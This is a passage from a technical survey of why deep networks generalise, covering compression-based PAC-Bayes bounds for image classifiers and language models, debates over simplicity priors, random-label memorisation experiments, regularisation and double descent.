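The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true error of a function fixed in advance exceeds its sample error by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. The bound for a finite class gave each of $N$ functions the same share $\delta/N$ of the permitted failure probability, whereas here each function $h$ gets the share $P(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2} = P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root above. The probability that the true error of at least one function exceeds its bound is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability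 at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all functions at once, including the one that training produces from the data, whatever the optimiser.

Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that this is essentially structural risk minimisation, with a penalty for each function that depends on its weight.

One convenient way to choose the weights is to give each function a binary codeword, such as 0, 10, 110 or 111, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. A function whose codeword has $K$ bits gets the weight $2^{-K}$. The weights in this example are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, and the sum is never more than 1 for any code of this kind. The term $\ln(1/P(h))$ is then $K \ln 2$, so the bound on the gap is smaller for functions with shorter codewords.

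For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, at 95% confidence, the bound limits the generalisation gap to about 0.083 for a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe, 0.26 for 10,000 bits and 0.83 for 100,000 bits. Beyond about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the limit exceeds 1 and is vacuous. A network with ten million weights stored at 32 bits each takes up 40 megabytes, so the bound is useful only if the function the network computes has a far shorter description than the list of its weights.

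A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can find this length in general, but any working description of the function gives an upper limit. Wilson's method is to train a network by any means, measure its training error, compress it into a file of $C$ bits, and use $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$ in place of $\ln(1/P(h))$. The second term accounts for specifying the file's length. For a 10,000-bit file, the first term is about 6,931 and the second is about 18. The architecture and the decompression program don't count towards $C$ as long as they don't depend on the data.

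### A hard constraint as an extreme prior

A prior can give each of $N$ functions a weight of $1/N$ and every other function a weight of zero. For the $N$ functions, $\ln(1/P(h)) = \ln N$, so the bound is the one for a finite class. For any other function, $1/P(h)$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. A hard constraint is therefore the special case in which the prior is uniform on a subset and zero elsewhere.

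Removing the constraint barely loosens the bound for functions in the subset. Suppose the subset contains $2^{1000}$ functions, and we move half of the total weight to functions outside it. Each function in the subset then has half its former weight, which adds $\ln 2$ to a numerator of about 696. With 50,000 examples, the bound for each of these functions rises by 0.004 percentage points. Functions outside the subset now get guarantees too, although these are weak where the weight is spread thinly. The comparison assumes that training returns the same function with or without the constraint. Without it, training might return a function with so little weight that the bound is useless.

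Choosing a prompt for a language model shows how much the weighting matters when the class is huge. If a prompt can be any sequence of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a uniform prior assigns 1,561 bits to each prompt. With 1,000 test questions used to choose the prompt, the generalisation gap could be as large as 74 points. A prior that favours fluent English might assign a fluent prompt only 3 bits per token, which would lower the limit for that prompt to 32 points. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts can make bounds with uninformative priors vacuous, especially when there are few examples, and uses more informative priors to seek tighter bounds.

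### Support and weighting

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, distinguish two properties of a prior that are often both called "complexity". The support is the range of data sets to which the model assigns a probability above zero. The inductive biases are the relative probabilities it assigns to them. If the support is too narrow, it can exclude the right answer, just as a hard constraint can. A model with wide support can also fail if it spreads its probability so evenly that the data barely favour one solution over another.

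The countable-hypothesis bound shows both failures. It gives no guarantee for a function outside the prior's support, where $P(h) = 0$. There are at least $10^{50000}$ ways to sort 50,000 images into ten classes, so under a prior that treats them all alike, $\log_2 1/P(h)$ is at least 166,000 bits for every function. The bound then limits the gap between training and test error to at least 1.07 for every function, including the correct one, although the gap can never exceed 1.

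Wilson and Izmailov recommend a model that can represent any solution we think possible and that weights those solutions to suit the problem. They cite convolutional networks as a good example for images, because these networks can represent many solutions but their structure favours the kind that image problems need.

### Averaging over many solutions

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the same idea from one function to a probability distribution $Q$ over functions. The name combines "probably approximately correct", the type of guarantee, with the Bayesian habit of starting from a prior. Instead of returning one function, the learner draws one from $Q$ each time it needs a prediction. In McAllester's version, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

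$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_D(h) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(m/\delta) + 2}{2m-1}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from the prior. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) explains it in terms of code length. It is the number of bits needed to describe a particular function drawn from $Q$, minus the bits that single it out from the others, which aren't needed if any function drawn from $Q$ will do. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and each could take any of eight neighbouring values without affecting the training error. Letting $Q$ range evenly over all these settings shortens the description by 3 bits per weight, or 3,000 bits in total. The bound is therefore tighter for solutions whose weights can change without affecting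 the training error.

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the PAC-Bayes bound is close to the countable-hypothesis bound. PAC-Bayes bounds can therefore apply to ordinary trained networks, which is why many authors use the name "PAC-Bayes" for both kinds of bound.

### Compressing image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a deep network in 2017, on a two-class version of the MNIST digits. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues compressed a trained network with standard tools and obtained a non-vacuous bound of 96.5% on the error rate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They described their bounds as "far from tight".

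Lotfi and colleagues made the description much shorter by training fewer numbers in the first place. They write the network's weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + A\,w,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random starting weights and $A$ is a fixed random matrix with far more rows than columns. Training adjusts only the short vector $w$. They then round its entries to a few learned values and encode common values in fewer bits. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild $\theta_0$ and $A$, so the file needs to contain only $w$ and the list of rounding values. Harder problems require a longer $w$, so the code length adapts to the task.

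Their best MNIST network fits into 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the countable-hypothesis bound would limit the gap between training error and error on new images to about 13 percentage points. A sharper PAC-Bayes bound limits the total error on new images, which is the training error plus this gap, to at most 11.6%.

Lotfi and colleagues report an error bound of 16.6% for CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence, and Wilson cites this as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. To get this figure, they trained a network on some of the training images, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound from the remaining images. They found that almost no learning took place in the second stage, so the bound in effect measured the first network's error on held-out data. They conclude that bounds computed this way do not explain generalisation. When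 the prior was independent of the images, the bound was 58.2%. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced it to 35.1%, although that bound doesn't account for what the network learned from ImageNet.

Random guessing has an error rate of 90% on CIFAR-10, so a bound of 58.2% is informative. The bound applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than one trained normally. Lotfi and colleagues also note that their bounds are tighter for networks with fewer weights, whereas in practice larger networks tend to generalise better.

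### Language models

Language models raise two extra difficulties. Consecutive tokens are not independent examples, and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. Early bounds avoided the first by counting each document as one example, but models have hundreds of times as many weights as training documents. According to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, this required compressing the models so heavily that their performance suffered badly.

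Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead. They also mix the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, which caps the loss. If $D$ is the number of training tokens, $V$ the vocabulary size and $K$ the length of the compressed model in bits, their limit on the gap is roughly

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss from compression}, \qquad C = \frac{K\ln 2}{D}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies between tokens. The largest term is proportional to $C$, whereas in an earlier bound it was proportional to $\sqrt{C}$. This is an improvement when $C$ is well below 1.

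They give an example with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight after compression and a vocabulary of 50,000. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound on the loss is 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of 13.5% on the training text, at least 2.2% under the bound, and 0.002% for guessing.

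The actual results use the Pythia models, a public family, with each weight rounded to 4 bits. The bound improved as the models grew from 70 million weights into the billions, although the results exclude the largest model because it did not compress properly. The guarantee covers what would happen if each token were drawn afresh after the same preceding text, so it does not extend to new documents.

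*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds for pre-training, by compressing the course of training instead of the final weights. The method trains two models side by side, a teacher that learns from real text and a student that learns only from text it generates itself. At each step the student generates a series of random batches, and the teacher selects one by a rule that makes the selected batch a typical sample of the teacher's own output. The code for the student is the list of selected positions, such as "the fifth batch, then the second". Someone with this list, the starting weights and the random seed can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher or the real text.

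Encoding each choice takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$ bits, where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution over batches and $P_t$ the student's. Where the two agree, the student learns nothing new and the choice takes close to zero bits. The total length therefore depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher, and only indirectly on the number of weights.

For models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, the compute-optimal ratio, the code used about 1 bit per weight. In the formula above, with a vocabulary of 50,000, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 lowers the sum of the $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$ terms from 2.0 nats to 0.64. Qiu and colleagues' bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they tightened further as the models grew, because the bits per weight fell.

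The bounds apply to the student, which only approximates the teacher. The code also never gets shorter during training, so it still includes information that the student has forgotten. Finding the accepted batches would take time that grows exponentially with the divergence, so the code is a tool for measuring, and Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without carrying out the search.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the approach to a later stage of training that uses problems whose answers a program can check. They compress only the change from the pre-trained model, which had 4 billion weights. A teacher model first learns the task with a larger update. A student model then learns to imitate the teacher, with the change to a weight matrix determined by 16 adjustable numbers that are later rounded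 to five levels.

The lower bounds on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51% and came within 6–11% of the student's. Training sets of roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million problems helped achieve these bounds. Because pre-training supplies the prior, the result does not explain what the model had already learned. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the same source as the training problems. The prior must also be independent of the training problems, which it is not if they were already in the pre-training text.

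### Wilson's case against restriction

Wilson concludes from such bounds that a general-purpose learner should combine a flexible function class with a preference for functions that compress well. On this view, restricting the class is unnecessary and often undesirable.

Restricting the functions a network can represent is unnecessary for a generalisation guarantee. The network may be able to represent functions that would generalise terribly, but they don't affect the bound unless training returns one of them. Whether a restriction is undesirable depends on how confident we are in it. With 500,000 examples, a function that takes 10,000 bits has a gap between training and test error of at most 0.083, the same as a 1,000-bit function with 50,000 examples. More data can therefore make up for a function's low weight, but a restriction gives the functions it excludes zero weight, so they can't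 be learned from any amount of data.

The bounds also give some support to restrictions that suit the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with networks built so that rotating the input rotates the internal signals to match. On rotated digits, the constrained networks were more compressible and had better bounds, because the code for their weights didn't have to describe the rotational symmetry.

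Wilson also argues that these bounds explain benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. The bounds do distinguish real labels from random ones. A function that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits to describe, so its bound is correctly vacuous. The argument is less convincing when only some labels are noisy. If a random tenth of them are wrong, describing the errors alone takes about 39,000 bits, so the countable-hypothesis bound for an exact fit is at least 0.52. The network's actual error on equally noisy new labels might be only a little above 10%, so the bound is consistent with good predictions but doesn't explain them. The bound for low-norm fits in linear regression does much better here because it can approach the noise level, but it requires stronger assumptions.

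### Simple in which language?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how Wilson and others use the idea of simplicity. The classical theorems are about simple classes of functions, whereas the newer accounts define simplicity as a property of a single function, such as a short description or a low norm, and then invoke Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling such a property "simplicity" obscures a substantive assumption about which functions are good.

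Their first reason is that the length of a description depends on the language. Suppose a function $g$ needs 100,000 bits in some language. We can define a new language in which the codeword for $g$ is 0 and every other function keeps its old codeword with a 1 in front. Now $g$ takes one bit, and with 50,000 examples, the limit on its gap drops from 0.83 to 0.006. Both limits are valid if we choose the language before seeing the data. But unless we are very lucky, $g$ will misclassify most of the training images, and the new limit guarantees only that it does about as badly on new ones.

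Wilson answers with the invariance theorem, which says that a function's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between them. Wilson puts the translator's length at kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This answer is reasonable for a language model, because a kilobyte spread over 20 billion tokens adds less than a millionth to $C$. It is not reasonable for small image sets, because with 50,000 examples one kilobyte is enough by itself to allow a gap of 0.24. The whole compressed MNIST network took only 0.38 kilobytes. A translator for the language with $g$ built in would also be about 100,000 bits long, because it has to contain $g$.

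Their second reason, which holds even if everyone agrees on a language, is that a preference for short descriptions leads to accurate predictions only if some function with a short description fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues apply this to compression bounds. Such bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, so the link to generalisation depends on an assumption about the problem.

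The classical theory also has to assume that the class contains a good function, but it guarantees a small generalisation gap before training starts. With a large class and a prior, we can only check after training whether the prior gives the returned function a high weight.

The claim that no theorem connects the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation is too strong if it covers the countable-hypothesis bound, which holds for each function under any distribution of data. But the proof of that bound relies on counting. In any language, at most $2^K$ functions can have codewords of $K$ bits or fewer, so functions with short descriptions always form a small class. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' view that the theorem gives no special status to functions that seem simple to us.

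For a particular trained network, compression bounds can use a measurement instead of assuming that a simple function fits the data. Finding a short code for a network with low training error shows that such a function exists, and the gap between its training error and its error on new data is probably small. The measurement doesn't explain why training found such a function. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, where the training curve is evidence that a model contains little information but doesn't explain why.

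### Why short descriptions might fit the data

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possible sources of an explanation for why a preference for simplicity works, one of which is the world itself. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the corresponding claim about the world hard to accept in such a general form. They add that the success of machine learning can't be evidence for it here, because they are trying to explain that success.

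Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose categories, standardise measurements and assemble collections. This process only has to leave patterns that a learner can find by trying a very large number of them; nobody has to put specific patterns in by hand. CIFAR-10, with its ten tidy classes, fits this description better than internet text, which people mostly collect as it is.

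The most cautious answer limits the claim to particular domains. Batterman and Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that recur across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Teney and colleagues reported in 2025 that the preference for simplicity in standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some tasks, such as learning from tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this approach as a retreat, because it gives up the generality of the classical principles and may identify useful preferences that have little to do with simplicity.

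An experiment by Lotfi and colleagues fits the local answer well. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, it became much less compressible and its bound became worse than the fully connected network's. Shuffling did not hurt the fully connected network, so the pictures were still as informative to a learner that ignores which pixels are neighbours. Convolution gives short descriptions of what distinguishes a cat from a truck only when neighbouring pixels are related.

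## Training on random labels with and without regularisation

Suppose we replace every label in a training set with one drawn at random. The images now carry no information about their labels, so a network can lower its training error only by memorising each image's label. Training on this data directly tests the idea that regularisation works by removing functions. If weight decay or dropout left a class of functions small enough to explain good generalisation, that class would almost certainly contain none that fit the random labels, and training would fail. Error on new images must be at chance level, so a small generalisation gap would require training error close to chance as well.

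Testing a training procedure on one set of random labels gives evidence about nearly all labellings. If the procedure could fit only one labelling in a thousand, it would fail on a random draw 999 times out of a thousand.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues ran this test in 2016. They drew the random labels once, kept them fixed throughout training, and otherwise used the same settings as for the true labels. In their larger experiment, they trained Inception V3, a deep convolutional network, on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent, with a dash for combinations they did not report.

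| Regularisers | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 |
| Weight decay | 90.60 | 67.18 | 87.81 |
| Data augmentation | 92.33 | 72.95 | – |
| Weight decay and dropout | – | – | 91.18 |
| All three | 92.18 | 77.84 | – |

With weight decay, Inception still reproduced 87.81% of the random labels, about 1.1 million. With dropout as well, it reproduced 91.18%. Dropout is unlikely to make memorising easier, so the difference probably comes from chance or from settings that happened to suit one run better. Zhang and colleagues did not tune the settings for random labels, and they suspect that some tuning would have produced a perfect fit.

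On new images, the network trained on random labels with weight decay was right about 0.1% of the time, so its generalisation gap was 87.7 percentage points. With the same decay and true labels, the gap was 23.4 points. A bound that depends only on which functions training with decay can reach is the same in both cases. It has to allow for a gap of 87.7 points, so it can't explain one of 23.4. (Rademacher bounds become uninformative for the same reason.)

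On CIFAR-10, a small version of Inception and a fully connected network with three hidden layers both fitted 100% of the random labels when trained with weight decay. A network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21%, against 99.34% without decay. AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Inception also fitted more than 99% when Zhang and colleagues cropped the images, or flipped and rotated them, afresh on every pass, though it is disputed whether such augmentation restricts functions in the same sense as the other methods.

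Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". The CIFAR-10 results with true labels support the first half of this claim. Inception classified 85.75% of test images correctly with no regulariser and 86.03% with weight decay. On ImageNet, the first half holds only in a weak sense, because the network generalises without regularisers but does so much better with them. Its test accuracy without them was 59.80%, far above the 0.1% of random guessing, and the three regularisers together raised it to 77.8%.

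### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ numbers each, a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights is enough:

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,[a\cdot x - b_j]_+$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and there are $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ outgoing weights $w_j$. We choose $a$ so that $a \cdot x$ is different for every training input, which places the inputs at distinct points on a line. Then we put one threshold just before each point. The first input activates only the first hidden unit, the second input activates the first two, and so on. We can therefore set $w_1$ to fit the first label, then set $w_2$ to fit the second without changing the output for the first input, and continue this way for the remaining inputs.

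For example, suppose three inputs lie at positions 1, 2 and 3, with targets 1, 0 and 1, and thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first target requires $0.5\,w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. The second requires $1.5 \times 2 + 0.5\,w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -6$, and the third gives $w_3 = 10$.

This comes to 102,352 weights for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colour channels. The small Inception network has sixteen times as many. The construction shows that a network of this form can represent every labelling, but not that gradient descent would find the weights, which is why the training runs matter.

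### Stronger penalties

The experiments used each network's default weight decay, so they don't show what a stronger penalty would do. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, they also don't rule out bounds that use properties of the trained network, such as its margins. Inception is a poor test of weight decay in particular, because batch normalisation cancels the scale of most of its weights, so shrinking them doesn't worsen its fit. The fully connected networks don't use batch normalisation, so their near-perfect fits are better evidence about weight decay.

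With weight decay, AlexNet fitted 100% of the true training labels but failed on the random ones, as the restriction account predicts. However, a penalty with a finite coefficient removes no functions from a network of fixed size, so AlexNet could still represent a function that fits the random labels. Decay may have penalised that function so heavily that a poor fit had a lower total loss, or gradient descent may have failed to find it. One could separate these explanations by training AlexNet without decay, when it fits 99.82% of the random labels, and then switching decay on. If the fit survived, gradient descent caused the earlier failure.

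A very strong penalty prevents learning. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a critical strength beyond which a penalty on squared weights drives a network to a trivial solution. The three-weight network with a slope of 1 reached such a solution when its best weights jumped to zero. A network in that state can fit neither random labels nor real ones. Evidence for the restriction account would have to show a regulariser preventing a network from fitting random labels while still letting it learn the true ones.

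*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) describes a regulariser that adds noise to the weights and penalises the information the noisy weights hold about the training set, with coefficient $\beta$. With ten classes, memorising one random label lowers the loss by about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats and requires about 2.3 nats of extra information in the weights. In theory, memorising therefore lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty if $\beta$ is below 1, but raises it if $\beta$ is above 1.

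They trained three different convolutional architectures on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. All three switched sharply from a complete fit to a poor one by the time $\beta$ reached 1. With real labels, a network could still fit the data over a wide range of $\beta$ values above 1. A pattern shared by many images lowers the loss on all of them, but the weights need to store it only once.

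This penalty prevents the network from fitting random labels by adding to the training objective for each nat of information memorised. Suppose that every image appeared ten times in the training set, always with the same random label. Memorising an image's label would then lower the total loss by 23 nats and still require only 2.3 nats of information, so it would improve the objective for any $\beta$ below 10. The network can therefore still represent the function that fits the random labels, but with the penalty it needs more evidence to learn that function.

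Fitting random labels therefore shows that a network's training procedure isn't confined to a small class of functions. Not fitting them is less conclusive, because the cause could be a small class, a strong preference for simpler functions or a failure of optimisation.

A hard limit on how far the weights can move from their random starting values can also stop a network from fitting noisy labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) studies inputs that form tight clusters. If two inputs in one cluster have different labels, the network can only fit both by turning a small difference in input into a large difference in output. The paper proves that the weights must then move at least a distance proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the size of the cluster. A limit below that distance would exclude every exact fit to such data. In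 classification, a network can satisfy such a limit by shrinking its output, but here the output has to match fixed numbers.

### Slower memorisation

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave effective capacity a formal definition. For a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, which includes both the architecture and the training procedure, it is

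$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \{\,h \;:\; h \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}) \text{ for some data set } \mathcal{D}\,\}.$$

Effective capacity includes every function that training would return on some dataset, including one with random labels. A training procedure that can fit random labels therefore has a large effective capacity, even if it returns only simple functions when trained on photographs. Arpit and colleagues conclude that a measure of capacity that ignores the data is unlikely to explain generalisation.

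In "A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks", Arpit et al. (2017) compared several regularisers on real and random labels. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with each regulariser at many strengths, including dropout rates of up to 0.9 and weight decay coefficients of up to 1. They then plotted the final training accuracy on random labels against the best validation accuracy on real ones. Dropout was the most effective at reducing memorisation without harming accuracy on real images, especially when combined with adversarial training.

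Arpit and colleagues describe this as control over the speed of memorisation, but their experiment can't show whether the networks would eventually have fitted the noise. By default they halved the learning rate every 15 passes through the data, so after 150 passes it was about a thousandth of its initial value. A network that memorised slowly could stop making progress before it had fitted the labels. Zhang and colleagues' results with augmentation suggest that the learning-rate schedule matters. Their Inception network fitted random labels on altered images only after they trained it for longer and changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. (They call it the weight decay factor, but 0.95 is the number they multiply the learning rate by on each pass.) After 90 passes, a factor of 0.95 leaves the learning rate below 1% of its initial value, while 0.999 leaves it at 91%.

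The difference in speed comes partly from the data. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, it classified some images correctly almost every time and others almost never, which suggests that the easy images share patterns. On noise, this rate varied much less between images. When they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. Over the same period, the network's predictions became more sensitive to changes to the images too small for a person to notice.

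If a regulariser delays memorisation, its benefit depends on when training stops. *Generalization in Deep Learning* suggests that weight decay at its usual strengths may work as a restriction only when combined with early stopping, and that without early stopping it may help by favouring functions that suit the data better.

### Low-rank weights

Real and random labels also leave different traces in the weights. The effective rank of a weight matrix measures in how many directions it stretches vectors appreciably. If $p_i$ is the $i$th stretch factor divided by the sum of all of them, one common definition is

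$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal factors give an effective rank of 4. If one factor is much larger than the others, the effective rank is close to 1.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network on true and on random labels. The middle layers had a lower effective rank with true labels. In separate experiments, on tasks from image classification to language modelling, stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank, and too much of it made the weights collapse towards zero. The two sets of experiments don't directly test whether decay helps by favouring the kind of weights that true labels produce, because Yunis trained the fully connected network without weight decay in the label comparison.

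*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports a later experiment that comes closer. The paper introduces a form of decay that subtracts the same amount from every stretch factor instead of shrinking them all by the same fraction. Suppose a matrix has stretch factors of 10 and 0.1. Ordinary decay of 1% reduces them to 9.9 and 0.099, while subtracting 0.01 gives 9.99 and 0.09. The subtraction removes a tenth of the small factor but only a thousandth of the large one, so the effective rank falls.

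They trained networks on 3,000 MNIST digits after randomising up to 60% of the labels. At the highest noise level, spectral decay improved accuracy on clean test digits by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary decay, and the networks memorised fewer of the wrong labels. They also fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on four text classification tasks, penalising the change from its original weights. The gain on these tasks was at most 4.6 points.

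Andriianov and colleagues suggest that lower rank limits the network's capacity to memorise. This may be true of the networks that training reaches, but their method doesn't fix the rank or rule out any weight settings. They also compared the networks after a fixed number of passes through the data, 60 for the digits and 25 for the text, so slower memorisation could account for some of the gain.

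### Less memorisation does not always help

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation while a network learned from true labels. They gave each training image an extra random label and added a separate output layer to predict it from the network's internal signals. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels, so the measurement didn't affect the rest of the network. By the end of training on ImageNet, this layer could predict about 70% of the random labels. It failed to predict them when attached to an untrained network, which suggests that the trained network had learned features specific to individual images.

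On CIFAR-100, weight decay, dropout and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty) all lowered accuracy on the extra labels. Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that directly targeted memorisation and could reduce this accuracy to chance. On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, as the classical account predicts. On CIFAR-100, it left training accuracy unchanged and lowered test accuracy, even at small strengths. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising helps when a data set contains only one or a few examples of some kinds of image, because a new image of that kind may resemble one the network has memorised.

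*Generalization in Deep Learning* advises stopping training early when labels are noisy, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that this may be unnecessary for larger networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled pictures, plus 1,400 pictures of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In smaller or shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks performed best after they had fitted every car, and got little or no worse with further training. The main experiments used neither weight decay nor augmentation, so the architecture and the optimiser must have kept the noise from harming the predictions.

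Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show how this can happen in a kernel method, a simpler model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. With many input dimensions, the similarity measure splits into a part that learns the rule shared by all examples and a part that connects each training example only to itself. The second part can fit a wrong label with almost no effect on predictions elsewhere. If the second part is too weak, the shared part has to fit some of the noise, and early stopping helps. When the two parts are best balanced, the model predicts most accurately at the end of training, when it fits every label. How training gives a deep network a similar balance is still unknown.

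## Enlarging the network and altering its preference for simple functions

On the restriction account, a larger network should overfit more. On the preference account, size alone should not increase overfitting, but changing which functions training favours should affect it, even in a network of the same size. Researchers have tried both enlarging the network and changing this preference.

### Widening past an exact fit

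Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 100 pixels, without an explicit regulariser. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough to fit all 50,000 training images. Test error kept falling as the networks grew wider than this, and it did not rise even when the network had more weights than there were training images. On the restriction account, it should have risen, because wider networks can't fit the training images any better.

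Wider networks might have lower test error simply because they can represent a better function. To rule this out, researchers trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and replaced every image's label with that network's prediction. A small network could then represent the correct function exactly, so extra units were unnecessary, but test error still fell as width increased. Randomising 5% of the new labels did not change this trend. These results are averages over five runs with 2,000 training images. On the original labels, weight decay tuned on held-out images lowered test error slightly, and increasing width lowered it with or without weight decay.

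Neyshabur and colleagues conjecture that training favours exact fits of low complexity, perhaps those with a small norm. A wider network can copy any narrower one by giving the extra units zero weights, so widening cannot raise the smallest norm needed to fit the data. They also proved that, for a network with one output and weight decay, any width greater than the number of training examples is equivalent to infinite width. With 2,000 examples, going from 2,001 units to a million adds functions the network can represent but leaves the lowest penalised loss unchanged.

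### A peak in the error, and a penalty that removes it

Enlarging a model can increase its test error. In double descent, test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again.

Even linear regression can produce this effect. Suppose a label depends on 200 measurements, each an independent standard Gaussian. The squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and the label also contains noise with variance 0.25. We fit the model to 100 examples using a random subset of the measurements. With fewer than 100 measurements, least squares has one solution. With more than 100, there are infinitely many exact fits, and we take the one with the smallest norm. The table gives the expected squared error on new examples, which is 1.25 for a model that always predicts zero. The figures for the tuned penalty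 are approximate.

| Measurements used | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.44 | 2.02 | 8.80 | 8.53 | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| Tuned penalty on squared weights | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The peak comes from directions that the data barely determine. With 100 measurements, the examples form a 100 × 100 matrix whose largest stretch factor is about 20 and whose smallest is typically about 0.1. Least squares has to undo this stretching, so it multiplies the label noise by 1/20 in one direction and by 10 in the other. A penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ replaces the multiplier $1/\gamma$ for a stretch factor $\gamma$ with

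$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma^2+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 150$, the best value for 100 measurements, the multipliers become 0.036 and 0.0007. The penalty nearly eliminates the contribution of the badly determined direction and keeps most of the other. With all 200 measurements, the smallest stretch factor is about 4, so there is no peak even without a penalty.

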